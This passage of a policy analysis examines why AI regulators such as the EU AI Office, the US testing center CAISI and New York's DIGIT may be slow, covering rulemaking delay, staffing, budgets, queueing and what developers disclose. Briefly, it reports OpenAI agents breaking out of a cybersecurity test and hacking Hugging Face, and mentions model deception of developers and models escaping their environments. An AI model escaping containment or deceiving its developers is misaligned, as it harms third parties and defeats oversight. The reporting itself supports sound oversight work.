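The groups that procedure protects can also use it to delay a rule. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required regulators to draft hundreds of rules. According to Washington Monthly, financial industry groups regularly overwhelmed the rule-writers with comment letters and studies, which the agencies had to answer in detail. The groups also asked for more time, and an agency that refused risked a lawsuit for violating the Administrative Procedure Act or for inadequate cost-benefit analysis. Losing in court could end the agency's attempt to make the rule. When the article was published, the Securities and Exchange Commission had never re-proposed a rule that a court had overturned for inadequate cost-benefit analysis.

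Delay of this kind is partly procedural and partly something else, because it works through procedure but lasts longer or shorter depending on how hard the firms contest the rule. A regulator may also slow down before anyone sues, because it has seen what happened to other agencies. The largest AI developers have the money and technical knowledge to use the same tactics against a federal testing rule. They would have less opportunity in New York as long as the state's AI office, DIGIT, proposed no rules for them to contest.

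Critics can be too quick to blame industry for slow rulemaking. In *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, Carrigan and Mills (2019) discuss pipeline-safety rules whose delay people attributed to industry pressure, but they look for a cause inside the agencies. They tracked the job functions of the staff who worked on economically significant rules proposed over a four-year period, and found that rules took less time when a wider mix of staff was closely involved. An agency may therefore be slow because its lawyers, economists and engineers work in sequence rather than together.

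### Regulators that choose their pace

In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter argues that agencies use timing to protect their rules. A rule takes a lot of effort to write, and the president, Congress or the courts can overturn it or punish the agency for it. When these overseers are friendly, the agency has reason to finish quickly and lock the rule in, which Potter calls fast-tracking. When they are hostile, it can "slow-roll" the rule and hope that the political climate improves.

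Potter tested the argument on more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017). She used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an unfinished rule is to be finished in the next period under given conditions. Rules moved more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency. The difference was statistically significant, but that doesn't show whether a hostile president typically delays a rule by two weeks or two years. Critics of an AI regulator would need to know the length of the delay, because two weeks would hardly matter.

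An agency might take longer under hostile overseers simply because it is working harder on a rule that they will attack. Potter considered this and found that the rules' complexity did not account for the delay. It is harder to rule out that the overseers themselves change the pace. A hostile White House can hold a rule in review for months, and friendly legislators can press an agency to hurry. MacDonald and McGrath argue in *A Race for the Regs* that when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, its legislators push for quick rules to secure their policies before an election changes who is in charge. Rules would then move faster under friendly overseers even if the agency had no strategy of its own. But Haeder and Yackee found no sign of such a rush in their study of the Interior Department.

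The 2012 presidential election shows how hard it can be to tell who chose a delay. The Cato Institute's *Bending the Rules*, a review of Potter's book of that name, recounts that the EPA held a fuel rule until after the vote. Potter interviewed officials about the motive, which is better evidence than the dates alone. But the White House was also slow in that period. *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (Shaffer 2013), a post for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, describes an official inquiry into long White House reviews and highlights the role of election-year politics in them. An outsider may not be able to tell whether an agency held back a rule for its own protection or because the White House asked it to.

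Some agencies keep issuing rules despite political opposition. Potter's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *Writing the Rules of the Game*, describes the EPA after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010 and promised to eliminate "job-killing regulations". The head of the agency testified before the House twelve times in the first year, whereas her predecessor had appeared before Congress four times in two and a half years. The EPA still issued more than 150 significant rules during that Congress, about as many as during earlier ones. The president's support may have outweighed the House's opposition.

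Regulators can also move quickly for strategic reasons. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, an interview with Potter, reports her finding that agencies under pressure from interest groups write complicated proposals and keep the process short, so that lobbyists have less chance to examine them. A regulator that rushed out a technical rule on AI testing with a brief comment period might be avoiding scrutiny as much as one that delayed the rule for a year.

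### From "late" to "stalling"

It is tempting to infer a motive from a date. Jacobs (2014) notes that some scholars treat the very existence of delay as a sign of a principal-agent problem, meaning that the agency is following its own goals instead of those of the legislature that gave it the job. The inference from "the rule is late" to "the regulator is stalling" needs four premises:

1. The rule is late by some reasonable standard.
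2. The regulator could have finished it sooner.
3. The regulator itself decided to go slower.
4. It did so to escape its present overseers or to wait for better ones.

If procedure or a shortage of staff caused the delay, the regulator could not have finished sooner, so the second premise is false. The third premise is false when somebody else imposes the delay. For example, new presidents often postpone rules that the previous administration has finished. Brookings' *Regulatory Delay Across Administrations* counts the economically significant rules that three presidents delayed in their first year. George W. Bush delayed 44 of the 308 rules from President Clinton's last year, or 14%. Barack Obama delayed 2% of his predecessor's rules, and Donald Trump delayed 7% in his first term.

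An agency that delays a rule because it has more urgent work meets the first three premises, since it could have finished the rule by taking people off another one and decided not to. It does not meet the fourth premise, about motive, because it would have made the same decision under any overseers. The same is true of an agency that is waiting for evidence, which could issue a rule now but expects to write a better one later.

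In *Divided Agencies* (2022), Feinstein and Wood found that agencies tend to take longer over rules when their political appointees and civil servants are far apart in their views. They suggest that the extra time lets appointees gather and digest comments from outside experts who share their politics. If civil servants were instead obstructing the appointees, one would expect fewer proposals to become final rules, but these agencies were no less successful at finalizing them.

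In *The Law of "Not Now"*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) argue that, unless Congress has said otherwise, an agency may defer a decision because its resources are limited and other matters are more pressing, or because it needs more information. A statutory deadline overrides this freedom. The agency's reasons must also not be arbitrary, and it cannot use deferral to avoid ever carrying out the statute. Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews agency rules until 2012, so he knew the practice firsthand and perhaps had some interest in defending it.

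Jacobs suggests another defence, based on the legal scholar Alexander Bickel's argument that the Supreme Court is sometimes wise to avoid deciding a case. An agency might similarly be wise to make cooperative agreements with firms and leave a formal decision for later. The voluntary testing agreements between AI developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation resemble this approach. They can give a government experience of testing before it has to write binding rules, but the government may also settle for them instead of writing the rules.

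An agency that is stalling can also give any of these good reasons for delay. Officials who delay because they fear Congress will rarely say so in public if they can say that the agency needs better data.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations for an AI regulator

No study or official inquiry from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried to separate procedural delay from deliberate delay at an AI regulator. In the nearest recent work, which covers federal agencies in general, Bednar (2025) analysed more than 5,000 rulemakings and found that agencies with low capacity were more likely to leave rules unfinished, even after controlling for presidential priorities. This suggests that some delays that look like political reluctance happen because agencies lack the capacity to finish the rules.

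Court rulings offer little help in distinguishing delay caused by procedure from delay chosen by the regulator. Sant’Ambrogio (2011) called the courts' treatment of agency delay ad hoc, and Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, find that judges and scholars still lack a coherent framework for deciding when delay is unlawful.

The explanations do lead to different predictions, which an auditor or a legislative committee could check:

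| What to check | If procedure is slow | If the regulator is stalling | If it is waiting for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the time went | Mostly in consultation, outside review and litigation | Mostly between those steps, with little work to show for it | Between those steps, with tests or research under way |
| Other rules from the same office | Slow if they go through the same steps | Faster if they are uncontroversial | Faster if the evidence already exists |
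| What happens after a change of overseers | Little | The rule suddenly moves | Little |
| What happens when the evidence arrives | Little | The regulator finds a new reason to wait | The regulator acts |

Suppose the European Commission took two years to amend the AI Act's compute threshold after its own scientists advised a change. The objection period could account for at most six months of that, so the Commission would have to explain the rest. If DIGIT never proposed a rule, the comment period could not be the reason, because it would never have begun. DIGIT might be short of staff, or it might believe that no rule is needed, a judgment the law allows it to make.

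Official dates can hide who caused a delay. If the White House asks an agency not to submit a rule until after an election, the record will show a short White House review and make the agency look slow. Investigators would need internal messages and interviews to find out who asked for the delay.

Another obstacle is that an AI regulator may make only a handful of rules in its first five years, whereas Potter could look for a pattern across thousands. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) warns that a case study can make White House review look like the cause of a delay that came from uncertainty about the policy or controversy inside the agency. A single rule gives researchers nothing to compare, so they can't tell which caused the delay. Comparing several rules from one AI office would help a little if they were about equally difficult.

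With frontier models, it is also unusually hard to tell whether a regulator that blames delay on missing evidence is sincere. It can always say that a new model is due soon and that its results might change the rule, and this will often be true even when the regulator is stalling. Outsiders could judge its sincerity better if it had said in advance what evidence it needed and when it expected to have it. For example, if it wanted results from three models before fixing a test, it could say so at the start, and outsiders could see what it did after the third.

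## Technical staff and testing capacity

A regulator's technical capacity is the staff, skills, money, computing power and security clearances it can apply to a decision, including any tests the decision depends on. A shortage of any one of these can delay the decision, even if the regulator has plenty of the others.

### What each resource limits

An agency that has to specify how developers must test frontier models for the ability to help with cyberattacks first needs access to some models. It can use a released model like any other customer, but for an unreleased one it needs the developer's consent or a legal power, along with a secure connection that doesn't expose the weights. Without these, the agency can't start testing until the model is released. The European Commission has the power to evaluate general-purpose models and request information from their developers, while US federal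 testers rely on voluntary access. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promoted private evaluation firms, but the developers can limit what those firms see, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Computing power limits how many tests the agency can run and how long each can last. This matters more for AI agents, which carry out many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who checks only the outcome can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so someone has to examine every step.

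Both that work and drafting the rule take staff time. Engineers have to decide whether a low score means the model is weak or the test was badly set up. Lawyers and economists then have to turn the findings into requirements and answer the comments on them.

Pay affects all these steps because it influences who applies and who stays. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's recruitment problems to low pay, slow hiring and pressure to represent the member states.

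Security clearances limit which evidence staff can use. A tester without one can't check a model's answers about weapons against classified information or read an intelligence report on how attackers use the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. He is promoting his own bill to make the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, but his point about clearances holds regardless of the bill's merits.

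### Why a weak agency is harder to control

*Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty 2004) examines how low capacity affects delegation. In its model, a legislature passes a statute that permits a range of actions. The agency knows more than the legislature and has its own preferences. It aims for a particular action, but its actual action differs from this target by a random amount, which is larger when the agency is less capable. The agency may be punished if its action falls outside the permitted range.

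A legislature gains less from delegating to a weak agency because the results are erratic, even if the agency shares the legislature's goals. The legislature also has less control over the agency, because punishment depends less on what the agency tries to do.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A statute lets an agency set the strictness of a testing rule anywhere from 10 to 20, but the agency would prefer 24. A capable agency's rule lands within one point of its aim, so the rule is always lawful if it aims for 19 and always unlawful if it aims for 24. The threat of punishment therefore gives it a strong reason to obey. A weak agency's rule can land anywhere within ten points of its aim with equal probability, so the rule is lawful 50% of the time if it aims for 19 and 30% of the time if it aims for 24. Aiming for 19 improves its chances of obeying the law by only 20 percentage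 points, so it has little reason not to aim for the 24 it prefers.

The model addresses what an agency does rather than how fast it acts, but similar reasoning applies to deadlines. An office that expects to miss a deadline however hard it works has little reason to move staff from other tasks to try to meet it. This assumes that its overseers see only that it missed the deadline. If they could also see how hard the office had tried, they could punish it for idleness but not for bad luck.

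Huber and McCarty's argument is theoretical and concerns countries whose civil services are weak throughout, but the available data on US agencies are consistent with it. The low-capacity agencies in Bednar's study left more rules unfinished. Staffing mattered most to the Interior Department's speed when delegations were permissive. DIGIT's power to make rules is also permissive, so its staffing could matter a great deal.

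Huber and McCarty also describe a trap in which legislators facing a weak bureaucracy have little incentive to strengthen it. Congress is now debating how much to spend on its own AI testers.

### How much capacity regulators have now

The European AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* takes these figures from Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

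The Commission said in May 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But about six months before the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who was campaigning for more than 200 staff, counted around 85, only about 30 of whom were implementing the AI Act. The office therefore seems to have taken until 2026 to reach the size the Commission had announced for June 2024.

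The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after spending a year helping developers to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office in all. Forkast reports that the office is recruiting 40 contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, which would bring its total to about 165. That total appears to add the recruits to an older count of 125, so the actual number may be higher.

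The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models but doesn't regulate them. Voss put the institute's staff at over 150 in early 2025, all working on advanced AI. That was more than three times the size of the European safety unit in 2026, although the European office also has lawyers and policy staff outside that unit who work on the same models.

The American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The Associated Press calculates that this is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put the British budget at roughly $80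 million. If one technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The Associated Press reports that one director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

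In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US AI testing center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope the move will bring the center more influence and money.

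### The Great American AI Act

CAISI has no statute of its own, so an administration can rename it or change its mission without asking Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to change that in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On 4 June 2026, they released it for comment as a 269-page discussion draft, not yet formally introduced.

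The draft would write CAISI into law. It would also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes immediate opposition to the override from AI safety groups, including one that otherwise praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk.

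*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. A separate bill by Obernolte, which deals only with the center, got further, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June with $20 million a year. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in both cases he conceded that nobody yet knew the right number.

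NIST planned to expand CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to its June slides, *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

| Source of the figure | Amount a year | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's spending law for 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee |
| NIST's budget request for 2027 | $28 million | Sent to Congress |
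| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million, 2027 to 2029 | Discussion draft |

The center can spend only the money in the first row. The two bills and the amendment would authorise spending, but the center would get none of that money until Congress also appropriated it. House members who wanted more money for NIST's AI work therefore wrote to the appropriations committee (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

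By 1 December 2026 the Great American AI Act had not become law. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one, but she had not published the new text (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), relay a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her changes. Obernolte told others, possibly Vedomosti's reporters, that he hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

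### New York builds an office

New York had to set up a regulator as its law's start date approached. Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026 and then assigned several state agencies to prepare for it. Staff from the Department of Financial Services with experience in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation did much of the early work. On 21 September, almost six months after the signing, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that the state promised more full-time staff in the following weeks and months. Developers will pay assessments to the state, which could give the office a steadier income than CAISI has.

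On 10 November the state opened a portal where large frontier developers must register, giving them about seven weeks before the deadline of 1 January 2027, the day their duties begin. The state can act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers.

Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, a public university in the state. It will test frontier models and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), the official announcement, promises more than 80 researchers from across the state and computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project. Computer scientists Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing are the center's interim co-directors. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in backing, more than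 five times CAISI's yearly budget, though the $55 million is not an annual sum.

The center could give DIGIT expertise that a new office would struggle to hire. But the 80 researchers come from many institutions and presumably have other work, so they can't do as much testing as 80 full-time testers. They will also need access to models. None of the duties WRFA lists would require a developer to provide an unreleased model, and Empire AI's computers can't substitute for that access.

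Opening the portal on time is weak evidence that DIGIT can do harder technical work. It shows that the state can coordinate its agencies and meet a deadline, and a failure would have cast serious doubt on DIGIT's ability to do anything more difficult. But a registration form requires almost no judgement about AI. The office knew what information it needed, developers had little reason to oppose the form, and anyone could see whether the portal worked.

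DIGIT's harder decisions lack these advantages. It may have to judge whether a developer's threshold for a dangerous capability is too high, or whether a model's deception of its developer shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Experts could disagree about both, and a developer with a valuable model would have reason to contest the decision. The number of technical specialists DIGIT has hired by the middle of 2027, and how quickly it asks useful questions about the first frameworks it receives, would be better evidence of its capacity.

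### What extra capacity does to a queue

When work arrives unpredictably, it is easy to underestimate how much capacity affects speed. Gottheimer's bill would require the government to review each covered model before release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one team does all the reviews and can complete an average of 3 a month, while an average of 2.4 models arrive each month.

The team builds up a queue even though it has capacity for 25% more work than it gets. Three models may arrive in one week and none in the next three weeks, and a difficult review delays all the reviews behind it. The team can't use idle time in a quiet week to get ahead.

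Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average time a model spends in the system, from arrival to the end of its review:

average time = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate)

The formula assumes that models arrive at random and independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the team reviews models in order of arrival and that the rates stay the same for long enough for the averages to settle. With capacity for 3 reviews a month and 2.4 arrivals a month, the average time from arrival to the end of review is 1/(3 − 2.4), or about 1.67 months. That is about 50 days, including an average of 10 days for the review itself.

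If the team works a fifth faster and can complete 3.6 reviews a month, the average time falls to 1/1.2 months, or 25 days. The time halves because the gap between the rates of completion and arrival doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 reviews a month. The table, which uses 30-day months, shows that small changes in the number of arrivals have just as large an effect.

| Reviews possible a month | Models arriving a month | Average wait for a review | Average length of review | Total |
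|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 40 days | 10 days | 50 days |
| 3.6 | 2.4 | 17 days | 8 days | 25 days |
| 3 | 2.7 | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days |
| 3.6 | 2.88 | 33 days | 8 days | 42 days |

If arrivals reached 3 a month, equal to the original team's capacity, the queue would grow without limit.

Real reviews would probably vary less in length than the formula assumes. If every review took exactly 10 days, the average total would be 30 days instead of 50, and a team that was a fifth faster would cut it to about 17, still a saving of over 40%. Releases are also less independent than the formula requires, since developers often time them to answer a rival's, and this bunching would lengthen the queue. A regulator could shorten the queue by giving minor updates a quick check and saving full reviews for models that are substantially new.

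The original team would have nothing to review about a fifth of the time, and the faster one a third of the time. A budget committee might see this idle time as waste and cut the staff, even though the idle time keeps the queue short.

### Where money doesn't buy speed

The example assumes that an agency can buy a fifth more capacity immediately. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian networks, shows how long hiring can take. It lost about 1,000 people in the first months of President Trump's second term, then began to rebuild and waived its usual hiring limits. In June 2026 the Homeland Security secretary said that CISA probably needed around 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearances, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*.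 A bigger budget would have cleared them sooner only if the government had spent it on the clearance process.

The workload can grow before new staff arrive. Suppose the review team grows by a fifth after a year, and by then the number of models has also risen by a fifth, to 2.88 a month. The average time would be 42 days, only slightly better than the original 50. Before the new staff arrived, the average would have been rising towards 250 days (1/0.12 months).

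An agency may also leave authorised positions unfilled. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which oversees the ethical use of military AI, had filled three of its ten authorised positions. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* attributes this finding to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. Legislators who count authorised posts could therefore overestimate an agency's capacity.

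Agencies can borrow experts more quickly than they can recruit them. New York's center borrows academics, and the BRIDGE AI Act, a House bill, would have CISA try the same with specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. But the people who know most about frontier models often work for the models' developers. An agency that borrowed them to write testing rules would have to keep them out of decisions about their own employers, which would make them less useful.

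Some causes of delay have little to do with the budget. A larger appropriation would not by itself give CAISI a permanent director or restart its publications. There is also no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world. Money can pay for research to develop one, but nobody can promise when it will succeed.

Extra staff can shorten only the part of a rulemaking that depends on staff. If an 18-month rulemaking consists of 6 months of technical work and 12 months of consultation, outside review and waiting periods, a team that works twice as fast will finish the rule in 15 months. In the EU, a larger AI Office could prepare a new compute threshold sooner, but Parliament and the Council would still have three months to object.

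## What regulators know about new models

The European Union waited months to test Mythos, an Anthropic model, after US export-control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. More engineers at the AI Office would not have shortened that wait, because they had no model to test. Even a well-staffed regulator therefore lacks the information to make a sound decision about a model it has not seen.

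### Hidden models, hidden abilities and abilities nobody can measure

A regulator may not know that a model exists. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model, so a regulator that followed only product launches would have had no reason to think the model existed.

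More often, the regulator knows that a model exists but not what it can do. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares frontier models with other complicated products. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and predict its behaviour from public science. Many important technologies are also patented, which requires their inventors to disclose how they work. Frontier developers rely on trade secrets instead, and outside researchers can't reproduce the largest models for experiments. Much of what governments know about these models is what the developers have chosen to tell them.

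In other cases the developer doesn't know either, because nobody can measure the ability in question. METR, a research organisation that measures task horizons, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its true horizon might be 20 hours or 60. If a law required extra safeguards for models with horizons above 40 hours, nobody could tell whether it applied to such a model, even with all of the developer's files.

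Longer tasks take a lot of work to make, because someone has to time skilled people doing them. If METR wrote 100 new tasks of 40 hours each and three people attempted each one, the timing alone would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. A large team could finish in months, but by then models' time horizon might have doubled again.

Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has similarly complained that models have become so advanced that evaluating them is increasingly difficult and requires both expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. If a developer has no answer because of the limits of measurement, a regulator that mistakes this for secrecy will keep demanding documents from it.

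### Why a developer may keep quiet

A developer usually tests a model before anyone outside the company can, and it has the most to gain or lose from the regulator's reaction. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model can plan a cyberattack, while a regulator is deciding how strict a testing rule should be. The developer expects a frank report to lead to a stricter rule, so it has reason to report vaguely or not investigate its suspicion. The regulator anticipates this and gives little weight to a reassuring report, so it must either take time to run its own tests or write the rule without knowing what the model can do. Even a developer whose model is harmless has no quick way to prove it.

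In theory, the regulator could treat a developer's silence about test results as a sign that they were bad, but only if it knew which tests the developer had run. For example, if it knew that every developer had tested its models for hacking ability, developers with good results would want to show them, and the regulator could assume that the rest had bad results.

California requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but only of the assessments they choose to conduct. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

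Alarming reports can be self-serving too. A large developer might welcome a strict rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Some people in the industry have warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and Virkkunen suggested that these warnings could be part of the marketing, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

The limited evidence from Europe fits the argument that developers hold back information. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had shared information readily, while larger ones were hesitant (Bertuzzi, 2026). The larger firms hesitated to share even the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. The AI Office couldn't yet enforce the Act, so the firms risked little by waiting.

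### Why a regulator may not look

A regulator also has to decide how much effort to put into learning about new models. Political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, and separately the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, have studied what motivates agencies to acquire expertise. Their basic argument is that learning takes effort now and is useful only if the agency can later act on what it learns.

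An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. A study takes an agency 1 unit of effort and has a 30% chance of revealing a danger that the current rule misses. If it does, changing the rule would prevent 10 units of harm. When the agency is sure it can change the rule, the study prevents 3 units of harm on average. But if courts or legislators would block the change four times out of five, the average falls to 0.6 units, less than the effort the study takes, and the agency does better not to do it. The study is worth doing only if the change has at least a one-in-three chance of going through.

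On this reasoning, California's Department of Technology has only a weak incentive to study the compute threshold closely, because it can advise the Legislature on the threshold but can't change it. New York's DIGIT has more reason to learn about incidents than about compute, since it can make rules about reporting but probably not about the threshold. But the argument leaves out professional pride and curiosity, and CAISI tests frontier models even though it has no power to regulate them.

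An agency that does investigate may investigate the wrong things. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency whose overseer, such as a court, can only accept or reject its rule and sees only some of the work behind it. The agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. An AI regulator that expected a lawsuit might commission formal studies for the record and spend too little time using the models or talking to the engineers who built them.

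In the same model, the agency has no reason to hide its work from the overseer. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that making disclosure easier improves rules more than requiring it does. That conclusion does not apply to developers and their regulators, because it depends on both sides wanting a better rule, and a developer may prefer a worse one or none.

### Registration, reports and requests

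Registration is the simplest way to find out that a model exists. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would have to disclose each model's size and training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew about. Registration would not require a model to pass any test, so it could begin before better measurements were available. Only the government would see the entries.

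The registration proposal set its threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model then available, because the government's knowledge ended there. The threshold was not an estimate of where danger began. Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a worker has permission to work. The government could then quickly stop businesses from using a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

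New York registers large developers but not each of their models. In the EU, developers use a secure platform called EU SEND to notify the AI Office of each model that crosses the compute threshold, according to the European Commission.

| Channel | When the regulator hears | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| New York registration | By 1 January 2027 for large developers already covered | Which companies it supervises |
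| EU notification | Within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold | That a powerful model exists |
| New York incident report | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | That something has gone wrong |
| California incident report | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | The date, the reason it qualifies, whether internal use was involved and a short description |
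| New York quarterly summary | 30 days after the end of the quarter | The developer's own view of the risks from internal use |
| EU request for information | By a deadline set in the request | Answers to the regulator's own questions |

California gives developers a shorter limit of 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must report it to an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services.

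The incident deadlines differ in length, but all of them start when the developer finds out. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's systems on 1 March and its developer doesn't notice until 1 June. The developer would have to report the incident to New York by 4 June and to California by 16 June. That 12-day difference matters much less than the three months before anyone noticed. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

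If a developer assesses a risk in the first week of January, DIGIT may not read about it in a quarterly summary until 30 April. At the recent pace, at least two new models would take the lead on Epoch's index in that time. The summaries are still useful for risks that build up gradually, and DIGIT receives them even when nothing has gone wrong.

A fast report may also contain too little to act on. California requires only the few facts in the table, and amended reports are optional. LawAI notes that the state's law doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office can therefore only ask a developer to clarify a vague description.

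### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has a stronger power to ask questions. Under Article 91, published on the European Commission's website, it can open a structured dialogue with a developer and then send a formal request for information stating the legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq.

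The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests over the weekend of 29 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026).

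Virkkunen said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 companies received questions on copyright and training data, TVN24 reports. Together, these figures roughly match the Commission's total. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, apparently mistaking the total for that group. Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests.

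The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office asked, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments the models couldn't escape. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

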